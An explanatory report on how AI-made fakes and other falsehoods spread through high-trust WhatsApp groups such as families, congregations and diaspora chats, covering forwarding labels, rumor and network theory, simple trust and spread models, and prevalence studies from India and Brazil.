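# AI-generated deception in high-trust closed networks: family groups, congregations and diaspora messaging

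## What are high-trust closed networks, and how do messages travel through them?

A closed network is a set of private chats or groups that outsiders, including the platform's moderators, cannot ordinarily read. It is also a high-trust network when its members know one another, or have some other standing reason to believe what fellow members send. A family's group chat is the plainest example. A congregation's chat can be one too, as can a group in which migrants from one country swap news in their own language. Much of the research on such networks concerns WhatsApp, the messaging service that Meta owns. It has more than two billion users, according to Udupa and Wasserman (2025), in their introduction to the collection *WhatsApp in the World*, and over 530 million of them are in India, as Vaid (2025) reports in *How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?*

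Rumors spread through these groups well before generative AI, but a person with no special skill can now use AI to produce a plausible video, voice recording or page of persuasive text. The same relatives and fellow worshippers still pass the material on. Their trust in one another may help a deception spread or help expose it, and it is unclear in advance which it will do. Someone may lower her guard for a video her brother sends, but she may also listen when he tells her a video is fake.

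### Kinds of fabricated content

Synthetic media is images, audio, video or text that someone has made or substantially altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. An AI-generated photograph of an invented flood victim and a rumor written by a chatbot are both synthetic media, but neither is a deepfake. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, such as a recording of a politician slowed until the speaker sounds drunk, or footage of an old riot labeled with this week's date.

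WhatsApp uses a broader definition of AI content. For the labels on its public channels, it includes any picture, video or other media file that someone created or altered with an AI tool, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* (2026). A holiday photograph with the sky retouched by AI would count.

Much of the evidence about private groups concerns cheapfakes and ordinary written falsehoods, and those findings may not hold for deepfakes. For example, a doubtful viewer can sometimes expose a cheapfake by finding the original footage, but a wholly generated clip has no original.

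### Families, congregations and diaspora groups

WhatsApp makes no official distinction between private and public groups, so the research group Digital Witness Lab drew its own when it studied political messaging in the Indian town of Mandi. Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024) explains that the lab treated a group as private if it was small, its members knew one another and they implicitly expected privacy. It treated a group as public if it had at least six members and existed to broadcast to a community or to discuss public events. A family group is private on this test. A congregation's group with several hundred members, or a diaspora group that anyone with the link can join, may well not be private, even though its members think of it as their own.

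In a family group, trust rests on kinship. Members have what sociologists call strong ties, which are close relationships such as kinship or long friendship, and they have years of experience of one another's honesty. They also have a hierarchy. Udupa and Wasserman write that people in South Africa and Kenya see it as impolite, or disrespectful of elders, to correct a dubious message from a relative or church member they know. In India, Hindu nationalists have seen the value of this form and run WhatsApp groups modeled on kin groups.

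Trust in a congregation's group also rests on religious authority. A member may accept a message because the pastor or imam sent it, or merely because it appeared in the congregation's chat. During Brazil's 2018 and 2022 presidential elections, women in several favelas received messages in a church WhatsApp group that hailed Jair Bolsonaro as the "man of God", and according to Udupa and Wasserman they shifted their support from progressive parties to Bolsonaro. This observation from fieldwork concerns political persuasion in general, not AI-made content, and it cannot separate the effect of the messages from other influences on the women.

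Shared language and origin connect the members of diaspora groups. Two members may never have met, and may share only a home region and experience with the same immigration office. These groups also cross borders, which makes it harder to protect a single country's election. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, asked WhatsApp to slow forwarding at election time. In its reply, which appears in Mozilla's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*, the company objected that limits on users in one country would miss people messaging from overseas, some of them voters.

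### What WhatsApp can and cannot see

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipients' devices read a message, so WhatsApp cannot read it. According to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*, the sender's phone locks each message before sending it, only the recipients have the keys to open it, and the keys change with every message. WhatsApp does not count a chat with a business as end-to-end encrypted, and labels it accordingly, if the business has Meta store its messages or uses Meta's AI to answer customers. This exception does not affect chats among relatives or parishioners.

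WhatsApp therefore cannot search a family group for a known deepfake and delete it, as a moderator could on an open platform. The company can act on behavior instead, and told Mozilla Foundation that it bans over 8 million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. Such a system would not flag an uncle who forwards one fabricated video to his nieces. Fact-checkers see the video only if someone in the group sends it to them, for instance through a tipline, a messaging account that people can send suspect content to for checking. Researchers also depend on members to give them access to the group.

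WhatsApp offers several ways to reach more than one person, and they differ in size and in how personal the message looks on arrival.

- **Groups** let every member read the conversation and, ordinarily, post to it. In November 2026 WhatsApp began to raise the maximum size from 1,024 members to 1,500, a gradual change that WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out larger group chats with 1500 members* (2026) describes. Members can also share earlier messages with people who join later, so an old falsehood can find new readers.
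- **Communities** gather several groups under one hub, as a large church might do with its choir, youth and parents' groups. Each has an announcement group that can hold up to 2,000 members.
- **Broadcast lists** send one message to as many as 256 contacts, provided that they have saved the sender's number. Each recipient gets it as an individual message from the sender, according to WhatsApp's *How to use broadcast lists*. A note to 200 parishioners thus lands in the same place as a private word from the priest.
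- **Channels** are one-way public broadcasts. When it introduced them in 2023, WhatsApp said that they would not have end-to-end encryption by default, because they exist to reach a wide audience.

Channels are outside the closed network, but people can forward their posts into it. A forwarded post keeps a link to the channel, so the recipient can find out where it came from. Since August 2026, some channel administrators have been able to add a permanent AI label to a post, and in some countries the law requires them to do so. WABetaInfo describes this label as a feature of channels only.

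### Forwarding labels and limits

An ordinary forward has no such link, but it does have a counter. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that each message contains a hidden number that goes up by one whenever someone forwards it. The number travels with the message, and the phone uses it to decide which label to show, so WhatsApp does not have to read the message. The counter does not record who created the message or who sent it previously.

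WhatsApp deliberately left the original sender's name off its forwarding labels. When it introduced the first label in 2018, fact-checkers asked it to include the name, but the company told Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, that this would violate its commitment to privacy. Naming the sender would have made dissidents traceable, as well as people who start rumors.

WhatsApp tightened its forwarding rules in 2019, 2020 and 2022. In April 2025, a company spokesperson restated to Vaid the labels on forwarded messages and the most recent restriction.

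| State of the message | Label | Most that a user can do in one action |
|---|---|---|
| Never forwarded | None | Forward to five chats |
| Forwarded one to four times | "Forwarded" | Forward to five chats, only one of them a group |
| Forwarded five times or more | "Forwarded many times", with double arrows | Forward to one chat |

The limits apply to a single action, which a determined user can repeat, so they make a message harder to spread but don't cap how far it can go.

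WhatsApp says double arrows show that messages "did not originate from a close contact". The arrows don't indicate whether a message is true or AI-generated, so a widely forwarded prayer has the same arrows as a deepfake. WhatsApp told Mozilla that it had tested various label styles and that more complex wording could make labels less effective, particularly for people with low literacy.

Researchers often use the forwarded-many-times label as a sign that a message has gone viral, but it is a conservative one. The counter measures the length of one chain of forwards, so if fifty members of a group each forward a video once, each of the fifty new copies has a count of one. In the Mandi study, fewer than 150 of 8,169 messages of all kinds from 20 public groups had reached five forwards. Pulitzer Center reports that users often get around the forwarding limits by copying and pasting. *Don't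 Break the Chain*, an analysis of about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil, found that when WhatsApp had labeled an image or other media file as forwarded many times, 59 percent of its duplicates lacked the label.

### One video, step by step

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a video in which a government minister announces an end to pensions for people over eighty. The minister never said it, so the video is a deepfake. At this point, the maker knows which tool and source footage they used and why they made the video.

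The maker posts the video on an open platform. Viewers do not learn how it was made unless the maker or the platform labels it, but they can still judge it by the account's name, its other posts, the date, and perhaps replies pointing out that the minister was abroad that day.

When someone saves a video from a platform to their phone, the file contains the picture and sound but not the account name, the date, or any skeptical replies or AI label the platform displayed alongside it. Only a mark within the picture would survive, and the person could crop it out.

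He then sends the file to his cricket club's WhatsApp group. WhatsApp treats this as a new message, so the counter is at zero and no label appears. The other members cannot tell whether he filmed the minister himself. If he had sent it to a political group, the members might not have known that the group was political. Five of the 20 groups in Mandi did not identify themselves as political, although party workers managed or administered them, and WhatsApp has no way to tell members this.

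A woman in the cricket club forwards the video to her family group. It now has the "Forwarded" label, so her relatives can gather that she did not make it. They see her name above the video, but they cannot see that it came from the cricket club or who posted it there.

Her cousin forwards it to his church's group. The counter goes to two, the label stays the same, and the cousin's name replaces the woman's. If her sister had replied in the family group that the video was a fake, the church group would not see that reply, because a forward carries the message without the conversation around it. The double arrows will appear after three more forwards along this chain, when the video will already have passed through five groups without them. Anyone who saves the file and sends it as a new message will reset the counter to zero.

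### Relay, impersonation and two sorts of trust

The woman and her cousin took part in a relay, in which a trusted person passes on fabricated content that someone else made. In impersonation, the fabricated content imitates the trusted person. For example, a mother receives a message asking for money in what sounds like her daughter's voice, but her daughter never recorded it. The two can occur together, as when a deacon unknowingly forwards a deepfake of the congregation's pastor.

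They exploit trust in different ways, because trusting a sender can mean believing that she would not knowingly pass on a lie, or believing that she can spot a fake. The woman from the cricket club may deserve complete trust in her honesty but very little in her ability to spot fakes. Her relatives would be wrong to infer from her honesty that the video is real, since her honesty shows only that she is not knowingly sharing a fake.

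A 19-year-old from Mumbai told Vaid that some messages in his family group ended with the phrase "forwarded as received", which leaves the checking to the reader. Others ended with a long list of people who had supposedly vouched for the contents. He said these messages were almost always fake, but he did not say that AI had any part in them.

When someone impersonates the daughter, her honesty and judgment are not at issue because she didn't send the message. Her mother needs to find out who is speaking, and she may be able to do so by calling the daughter's usual number. Encryption is little help. Two WhatsApp users can compare a 60-digit code to confirm that nobody is intercepting their chat, but the code verifies devices and keys, not the voice in a recording.

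### What would count as amplifying or buffering

Trust amplifies deception if it makes people more likely to believe or forward false content, and buffers deception if it makes them less likely to do so. To find out which happens, researchers need to compare, for example, how people respond to the same false video from a cousin and from a stranger, or in a close-knit group and in a loose one. Counting the falsehoods in family groups is not enough, because the count does not show how many people would have believed them from another source.

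A high-trust relationship can also make someone less likely to believe a message but more likely to forward it. For example, a man may doubt a video from his uncle more because he knows how gullible his uncle is, yet still forward it to avoid slighting him.

Trust may raise belief in everything a relative sends, including true messages. Researchers therefore also measure discernment, the gap between how much people believe true messages and how much they believe false ones. Suppose people believe 60 percent of true messages and 30 percent of false ones from strangers, but 70 and 40 percent from relatives. Discernment is 30 points in both cases, so people are no worse at telling true from false. But they believe a third more of the false messages from relatives, which is amplification under the definition used here.

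## Why might trust make a group easier or harder to deceive?

Researchers studied how rumors pass among friends, neighbors and colleagues decades before deepfakes existed, and they disagreed about the effect of trust. Their evidence comes from studies of such things as wartime hearsay, office gossip and job searches. None of it concerns AI-generated content, so its predictions about a fabricated video in a family group still need to be tested.

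### Rumor as distortion and as problem-solving

The American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman argued in a 1945 paper (reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, 1960) that rumors about a subject circulate in a group in proportion to the subject's importance and ambiguity for the members. They later expressed this as importance times ambiguity, so a subject lacking either one produces no rumor. The minister's video about pensions would be both very important and very ambiguous to a family with grandparents over eighty, at least until the ministry commented.

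The formula has no term for who tells the rumor. A reliable aunt's word might reduce the ambiguity, leaving less to pass on, or her concern might make the matter seem more important. But Allport and Postman's account of motive suggests that trust would help a rumor spread. They argued that people pass on frightening stories partly for relief, because sharing a fear with a friend makes them feel less alone with it. A person who wants that comfort will turn to those closest to her, whether or not she has checked the story.

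The formula has lasted despite the common complaint that it was not derived from measurements of rumors. *Rumors Have Rules*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, presents a framework that still uses uncertainty and significance, and adds people's trust in official information.

Allport and Postman ran experiments on how a story changes as it is retold. One person heard a description of a picture, with about twenty details, and repeated it to a second person, who repeated it to a third, and so on through six or seven people. None of them could see the picture. After five or six retellings, about 70 percent of the details were gone. Those that survived tended to fit what the tellers expected. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments that used it, the final version had the Black man holding the razor.

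Forwarding a video avoids most of the distortion that occurs when people retell a rumor. The fifth person to receive a deepfake sees much the same video as the first, with all the persuasive detail that a spoken rumor would have lost, so only captions and discussion can introduce distortion. Allport and Postman admitted that listeners in their experiment could not question the teller, but people can in ordinary life, and anyone in a family group can ask the uncle who shared a video where he got it.

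That sort of questioning is central to a rival theory. In *Improvised news*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani (1966) saw rumor as a way people in a crisis solve a problem together when formal news channels have failed them. On this view, a high-trust group should be harder to deceive, since its members can admit ignorance and challenge one another at little risk.

Bordia and DiFonzo, in *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet*, looked for such deliberation in 14 rumors in internet discussion groups. They sorted the statements made over each rumor's life and found people working out together what was going on, with different patterns of anxious talk for rumors they dreaded and rumors they hoped were true. *Improvised news* also implies that people who ask around will consult official sources too. *Testing Shibutani's Prediction Of Information Seeking Behavior In Rumor* (2001)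 checked this with a survey of 1,042 households in Memphis, Tennessee, in the run-up to December 3, 1990, when many residents expected an earthquake that Iben Browning had predicted. As predicted by *Improvised news*, use of informal sources rose with use of formal ones.

However, deliberation may not lead a group to the truth. The Memphis survey also supported a prediction that rumors grow out of beliefs a community already holds. Relatives who read the same newspaper and vote for the same party have less information to pool than an internet discussion group, where a stranger may bring a fact that nobody else had.

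### Reputation, bandwidth and echo

The sociologist James Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, argued that close-knit groups make people trustworthy. He said a network has closure when a person's contacts also have ties to one another. If A wrongs B and C, and they know each other, they can share what happened, punish A together and give A a reputation, whereas strangers could only respond alone. Coleman's example is the wholesale diamond market in New York, where merchants let one another take away bags of stones to examine in private, with no formal insurance. A merchant who swapped a good stone for a fake would lose his family, religious and community ties.

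A family group has closure almost by definition, and anyone who keeps posting fabrications there is seen doing it by people whose opinion they value. Mark Granovetter (2005), another sociologist, observes that rewards and punishments often matter more when they come from people one knows. If so, trust should make the group harder to deceive, because members would hesitate before forwarding something doubtful and what they did share would be more reliable.

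For fabricated media, the weak point of this argument is detection. A diamond merchant can have a returned stone appraised, but relatives can hold a false forward against someone only if they find out it was false, and the better the fake, the less likely they are to find out. Closure also does more to keep people honest than to help them spot fakes, since the fear of disgrace that keeps an aunt from lying will not teach her to recognize a cloned voice.

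Coleman noted that strong norms constrain people as well as help them. A close family can enforce deference to elders as effectively as it enforces accuracy, and a niece who spots a fake then keeps quiet. He also noted that people save effort by relying on a spouse or friend to follow the news. This works well until the one relative who follows politics gets something wrong, because the others have no separate source to check it against.

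Ronald Burt, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, doubts that closure improves information at all. The blog post *Bandwidth and Echo* summarizes his article, which compares two hypotheses. Under the bandwidth hypothesis, which Coleman's argument depends on, a closed network carries more information to its members, including news of who is unreliable. Under the echo hypothesis, people choose what to disclose in conversation, so members mostly hear their own predispositions repeated and become more certain without learning anything. The post calls this "ignorant certainty".

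There is some evidence for the echo. Burt and Knez (1995), in *Kinds of Third-Party Effects on Trust*, analyzed the networks of a sample of senior managers and concluded that third-party gossip made people more certain of their trust or distrust of a colleague. In the interview *Ron Burt Says to Beware of Mobs*, Burt describes members of closed networks bonding by disparaging outsiders. A fabricated clip that shames a rival party or faith would suit that purpose well. Cowan and Baldassarri (2018), in *It could turn ugly*, found that Americans selectively hide their political views from people they disagree with, so a group can look unanimous when it is not. If four cousins in a family group doubt a video but say nothing, a fifth may take their silence for agreement.

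Still, gossip about a colleague is largely a matter of opinion, while members can check a claim that a minister announced the end of pensions. One member who checks and posts the answer can break the echo. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on how often members check and whether they post what they find.

### Weak ties and repeated hearings

Closure and echo concern what happens inside a group. In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) asked how things pass between groups. He defined the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of their relationship, their intimacy and the favors they do each other. Suppose Ana has strong ties to both Ben and Carla. Ben and Carla will probably meet, because Ana spends a lot of time with each of them, and they will probably get on, because close friends tend to be alike. Strong ties therefore tend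 to form triangles.

A tie is a bridge if it is the only path between two people. Ana's tie to Ben is not a bridge, because a message can also reach him through Carla. Nearly every strong tie has an alternative path like this, so bridges are almost always weak ties.

Granovetter applied this to rumors. If someone tells all his close friends and they tell all of theirs, many people hear the rumor two or three times, because close friends share friends. If the urge to repeat it also fades a little with each retelling, the rumor will probably stay within a few cliques. If the urge didn't fade, he added in a footnote, nearly everyone would eventually hear the rumor, and strong ties would only slow its spread.

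On this account, a fabricated video should have trouble getting into or out of a family. It is most likely to enter through a weak tie, such as the one between the woman in the cricket club and the man who posted the pensions video there. Once she shares it with her relatives, they may believe it because they trust her. Granovetter similarly proposed that whether a person trusts a leader depends heavily on having a personal contact who can vouch for him.

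Granovetter had little data on how rumors travel. Watts, in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, points out that his paper is almost entirely qualitative. Its main figures come from 54 people near Boston who had found a job through a contact. Only 17 percent had seen that contact at least twice a week, and 28 percent had seen them once a year or less. A colleague objected that most of a person's ties are weak, so most tips would come through weak ties by chance alone. Granovetter conceded that he lacked the data to settle the point.

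Aral and Van Alstyne (2007) argue in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Tradeoff* that as a person's network becomes more diverse, less communication flows through each channel. A cousin who posts forty times a day could therefore bring more new material into a family, both true and false, than a dozen acquaintances who each write at New Year.

Granovetter treated a retelling as wasted if the listener had already heard the rumor. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that some things spread only because people encounter them more than once. They call these complex contagions and include cases where the credibility of information is in question. A single tie to a distant acquaintance does little to spread such information, since one person cannot supply the confirmation that the recipient wants. Spreading it between two groups takes a wide bridge, meaning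 several ties that join them, such as a marriage and a shared church between two families. *Complex contagions* (2022) notes that strong ties form wide bridges naturally, because they cluster.

On this theory, people could come to believe a claim too startling to accept from one person after hearing it from several relatives. In *Workplace gossip and the evolution of friendship relations*, Estévez, Wittek and colleagues (2022) similarly found that negative gossip among coworkers damaged a relationship only if it came from more than one person.

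However, the theory depends on the assumption that nobody adopts anything until a fixed number of their contacts have done so. When Eckles and colleagues (2018) let people occasionally adopt sooner, in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, long ties sped up the spread after all. Both results may apply to the same WhatsApp message. Forwarding a video takes a couple of taps, and plenty of people will do it after seeing the video once, but they may need confirmation from several relatives before they believe it.

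### Vigilance, and how much a relative's forward should count

Network theories explain little about how a recipient decides what to believe. In 2010 the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, with five colleagues, proposed that people have a set of mental defenses against misinformation, which they called epistemic vigilance. People judge whether the source is competent and means well, and they compare the content with what they already believe. They know more about their relatives' competence and intentions than about almost anyone else's. A niece who has watched her uncle fall for three hoaxes can discount the next one he shares, and he has a reason to check it first because he would rather not look foolish in front of her. The theory therefore predicts that close relationships make a group harder to deceive.

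Trust makes a group harder to deceive only if people find out when they have been wrong. Many never learn which of last year's clips were false, and judgments they formed of a relative when fakes were clumsy may mislead them once the fakes improve. A worked example, in which all the numbers are illustrative, gives an idea of how much these judgments could mislead them.

A woman thinks that clips of a certain kind have a 0.3 chance of being true. Her cousin forwards true ones with probability 0.5 and false ones with probability 0.1. Out of 1,000 such clips, 300 are true and he forwards 150 of them; 700 are false and he forwards 70. So when a clip arrives from him, her belief in it should be 150 out of 220:

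P(true | forwarded) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.68

Her belief rightly more than doubles, from 0.3 to about 0.68, because the cousin is five times as likely to forward a clip if it is true (0.5) as if it is false (0.1). For this purpose, her trust in him is her estimate of that ratio. If he forwarded everything, the ratio would be one, and his forwards should leave her belief at 0.3.

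Now suppose AI tools improve the fakes so much that he forwards false clips with probability 0.4, though he is as honest as before. There are now 280 false forwards alongside the 150 true ones, so her belief should rise only to about 0.35. If nobody tells her that his judgment has become less reliable, she will keep using the old estimate and her belief will still rise to 0.68, almost twice what his forward now justifies. She would not make this mistake with a stranger whose forwards she had never given any weight.

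She can also make the opposite error. If she has read alarming articles about deepfakes and assumes the rate is 0.4 when it is still 0.1, she will give her cousin's true clips a probability of 0.35 when she should give them 0.68. She will then believe less of what he sends, whether it is true or false.

Then another cousin, with the same record as the first, sends her the same clip. If the two cousins judged it separately and the old rates still held, the evidence would be 25 to 1 in favor of the clip, and her belief should rise to about 0.91. But if both got it from one aunt and forwarded it without thinking, the second copy adds no evidence, and her belief should stay at 0.68, or 0.35 with the better fakes. WhatsApp does not show her where either cousin got the clip, so she may well count one source as two. This mistake is easy to make in close families, because the relatives whose agreement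 seems most convincing are also the most likely to have been listening to the same person.

### When can correction outrun forwarding?

Whether a fabrication spreads depends on forwarding as well as belief, and a simple model, similar to those that epidemiologists use for infections, helps to show how correction affects it. Let R be the average number of new groups that a message reaches from each group it enters:

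R = n · f · g · (1 − s · c)

Here n is the number of members who read the message, f is the chance that a reader forwards it, and g is the number of new groups each forward reaches. For corrections, s is the share of readers who see the message after someone has corrected it, and c is the proportion by which the correction reduces their forwarding. The message tends to reach more groups at each step if R stays above 1, and it dies out if R is below 1.

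The table's values are also illustrative. They assume 50 readers and one new group per forward, which fits WhatsApp's rule that users can send an already forwarded message to only one group at a time.

| Chance of forwarding (f) | Share who read after a correction (s) | Cut in forwarding (c) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | No correction | No correction | 1.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
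| 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

At an R of 1.5, a message that starts in one group reaches between seven and eight new groups at the fifth step alone. At an R of 0.6, it reaches an average of two and a half groups in total, including the first. The second row shows that a fairly good correction can slow a message without stopping it. To bring R from 1.5 down to 1, s times c has to reach one third. Even a correction that stops all later forwarding will fall short if 70 percent of the group have read the message before the correction appears.

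A 1942 survey illustrates why timing and reach matter. In February, the psychologists Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students about American losses at Pearl Harbor, and 68 percent thought them greater than the official report admitted. Two days after President Roosevelt denied the rumors in a broadcast, they asked a similar group of students the same question. About two thirds of those who had missed the speech believed the rumors, compared with 44 percent of those who had heard or read it. The survey measured belief, not retelling, and students who followed the speech may already have been more inclined to trust Roosevelt.

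In the model, trust can either increase or reduce the spread of a false message. It may raise f, if people send alarming news first to those they love. It may also raise s and c, if members speak up quickly and listen to one another when they do. In the table's last row, correction is as good as in the row above, but members forward twice as readily, and the message spreads again. A family could therefore correct falsehoods far better than a group of strangers and still pass on more of them. Granovetter's overlapping circles reduce the spread by lowering g, because a forward to a group full of the same relatives reaches hardly anyone new.

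The model treats all groups as alike, though real groups differ. It also keeps f fixed, whereas in a complex contagion f would rise as more copies arrived. Forwarding a video does not include the replies, so the model assumes that each group produces its own correction, but some groups will have nobody who can tell that the video is fake. The net effect of trust depends on the actual sizes of f, s and c, which researchers have to measure.

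## How much of what circulates in private groups is made with AI?

In samples from private Indian WhatsApp groups in 2023 and 2024, researchers found that about 1 percent of items or less were made with AI. In Brazil, AI fakes made up a quarter of everything one fact-checking agency checked in 2025. Both figures can be right because they are shares of different things. The share of all private-group messages made with AI remains unknown.

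### How researchers get messages out of encrypted groups

Encryption keeps researchers from reading a group's messages unless a member lets them in or passes the messages on. Many political groups circulate an invitation link that lets anyone, including researchers, join and receive the messages. The Mandi study that Pulitzer Center described covered public groups in a town of roughly 26,000 people. Joining gives researchers whole conversations, including messages that nobody forwarded, but it only works for groups that welcome strangers, and families don't post invitation links to their chats.

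Data donation, in which users consent to give researchers anonymised copies of their chats, reaches families. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) used a donation tool that discarded groups with fewer than six members, removed names, phone numbers and email addresses, blurred faces in images, and selected messages with the forwarded-many-times label. These steps protect people who never agreed to take part, but they remove evidence. A five-person household's group is excluded, and blurring hides the area where an annotator would look for signs of a face swap. Volunteers may also differ from their neighbors. All 31 donors in the Indian village studied were Hindu men, although Muslims make up a significant part of its population.

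A tipline receives only what somebody doubted and took the trouble to send, so it misses any fake that convinces everyone in a group. Counts of fact-checks also depend on which claims editors choose to check. They may prefer claims that are prominent, new or easy to settle, and a newsroom that hires a deepfake specialist will probably find more deepfakes.

### AI-made items in village groups

The clearest count from private groups comes from rural India. For *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella, a Rutgers University researcher who worked on all the Indian donation studies described here, collected data donated by about 400 users in three villages. They belonged to more than 1,000 groups, which had carried over a million pieces of content. Garimella concentrated on about 2,000 items that had the "forwarded many times" label between August and October 2023, reasoning that anything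 that spread widely should be among them. Annotators checked these items by hand and identified fewer than a dozen, or less than 0.6 percent, as AI-made.

Several of these items were deceptive. AI-generated pictures of a grand railway station circulated as photographs of the new station in Ayodhya, and an image of Prime Minister Narendra Modi passed as a natural phenomenon in Fiji. One video used lip-sync software to show a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. Other items were a meme mocking Gandhi's non-violence, an erotic video and an inspirational clip. The share of viral items that used AI to deceive was lower than 0.6 percent, because some items, such as a cartoonishly strong deity, would not be mistaken for news photographs.

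The count is a minimum, since annotators can miss convincing fakes. They found no AI-written text, and Garimella suggests either that AI tools were still poor at Hindi or that people cannot tell AI-written text from other text. If the second explanation is right, the study does not show how much of the text was AI-written. The finding for images and video is more reliable, because even if the annotators had missed half of the AI-generated items, the share would still have been only about 1 percent. But Garimella used a convenience sample, so the figure may not hold for other villages, let alone cities.

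Garimella gave a similar estimate during the 2024 general election, saying that "maybe 1%" of the content the researchers had seen was AI-generated (Context, *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, 2024). This was a remark to a reporter, so it should carry less weight than a published count. It is also an estimate of AI's share of all the content they had seen, which is easy to misread as its share of misinformation. If 1 percent of viral messages were AI-generated, all of those were false, and a quarter of all viral messages were false, AI would account for 4 percent of the false messages.

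A quarter is a realistic figure for one village. In the three-country study, Garimella and colleagues had annotators classify 1,391 viral messages from donated chats.

| Country | Donors | Groups | Viral messages | Share that was misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (one village, 2023) | 31 | 164 | 604 | 26 percent |
| Indonesia (students, 2024) | 74 | 97 | 177 | 30.5 percent |
| Colombia (mixed, 2024) | 75 | 140 | 610 | 10.5 percent |

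The study has no category for AI-made content, so these figures cover falsehoods of every kind. They suggest that AI had so little part in what spread because someone who wants to alarm a group can reuse an old story instead of generating a new one. Fact-checkers had already debunked 60 of the 158 false items from India, and some of the health claims and scare stories in the data had prompted fact-checks every year since 2016.

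Viral messages also come disproportionately from some kinds of group. Caste-based and Hindu nationalist groups made up 13 percent of the Indian groups but supplied 40 percent of the viral messages. Family groups were under 7 percent of the total. A count of viral items from donated phones therefore describes caste and religious groups better than it describes family groups.

### Five and a half million messages from an election

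*Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (Nemani and Garimella, 2026) uses a much larger donation. Survey teams visited 100 locations in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, choosing them to approximate its mix of ages, religions and castes. The 3,127 people they recruited there donated over 5.5 million messages from 4,818 groups. The messages date from April to September 2024, which included the general election. Only about a tenth of the groups were explicitly political.

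The study does not count AI-made items. Its annotators labelled messages with categories such as misleading, hateful and political. The definition of "misleading" deliberately includes cheapfakes and genuine footage in a false context, so a deepfake would get the same label as a miscaptioned photograph.

The study does measure how far different kinds of message spread. About 1 percent of all the messages (55,936) had the forwarded-many-times label, but the percentage varied widely by topic and format.

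| Topic | Text | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.1 | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| Violence | 0.8 | 5.7 | 24.3 |
| Health | 0.8 | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Religion | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Greetings | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Political videos were about nine times as likely as political texts to have the label. A deepfake video of a minister would therefore belong to one of the categories that spread most widely. This doesn't prove that people forward a message because it is a video, since campaigns may put their best material into videos.

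Because 5.5 million messages are too many for people to read, Nemani and Garimella tested whether AI models could find the misleading ones. They compared the models' answers with the majority verdicts of local annotators on 16,379 messages. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that were misleading with the share of misleading messages that were flagged; a perfect score is 1. The models scored 0.67 at recognizing political content but only 0.26 at recognizing misleading claims. Classifiers trained on artificially balanced data scored 0.54 on misleading claims.

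Some errors are obvious in the study's examples. The automated labels cleared a chain message promising all of India a free phone recharge from the billionaire Mukesh Ambani, and marked a video of someone in orange gloves holding a small bird as misleading. The models also did worse on ordinary messages (0.18) than on viral ones (0.36), so they were weakest on the local material that researchers know least about. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But the annotators often disagreed about what was misleading, so it is hard to say what a correct answer would be.

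The study also compared the messages with television news. Nemani and Garimella collected 1,607 headlines from the YouTube channels of five prime-time news anchors and sorted them into 98 topics. For each topic, they looked for WhatsApp messages with a similar meaning sent within a week of the broadcast. They kept the 45 topics with at least ten matches, which gave them 2,884 messages. About 62 percent of these were images or videos, and 59 percent were on topics they classed as pro-government.

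On average, 28 percent of a topic's matched messages had the forwarded-many-times label, compared with 1 percent of all messages. Nemani and Garimella conclude that television's stories are far more likely to go viral, but the comparison seems to overstate the difference. To save computing, they kept every viral message but only a random 5 percent of the others, so about 20 percent of the reduced dataset was viral before any matching. If the matches came from that dataset, as the method implies, each non-viral match represents 20 messages. Correcting for this lowers the 28 percent to about 2 percent, the usual rate for political content in the study.

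One of the 45 topics was a doctored video in which Amit Shah, the home minister, appeared to say that the ruling party wanted to scrap a quota system for disadvantaged castes. It was one of the best-known fake videos of the campaign. Context reports that its maker used old footage and basic editing tools, which makes it a cheapfake.

### What voters sent to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit

Before the 2024 election, Meta and the Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian fact-checking coalition, opened a WhatsApp tipline for suspected AI fakes. The alliance's Deepfakes Analysis Unit examined the submissions. Its head, Pamposh Raina, told Context that most of the manipulation was done with simple methods, though some items involved some AI.

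The tipline results support the low figures from donated chats. People knew the tipline was for AI fakes, so their submissions should have contained far more AI content than a typical group does, yet most were cheapfakes.

When the unit found AI, it was often in the audio. The unit wrote for the World Economic Forum (2024) that it saw fewer deepfakes during the election but more videos with synthetic audio tracks. It evidently uses "deepfake" only for fabricated pictures, though real footage of a politician with a cloned voice laid over it is also a deepfake. The unit reported some of these cases to the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, which banned a series of users.

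### Brazil's counts

Brazilian monitors have counted far more AI fakes, though mostly outside private groups. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* covers the October 2024 municipal elections. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, monitored 290 public political WhatsApp groups, along with websites and open platforms, from May 1 to October 27 and found 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes of local candidates. WhatsApp was the main platform for 25 of them, more than any other service.

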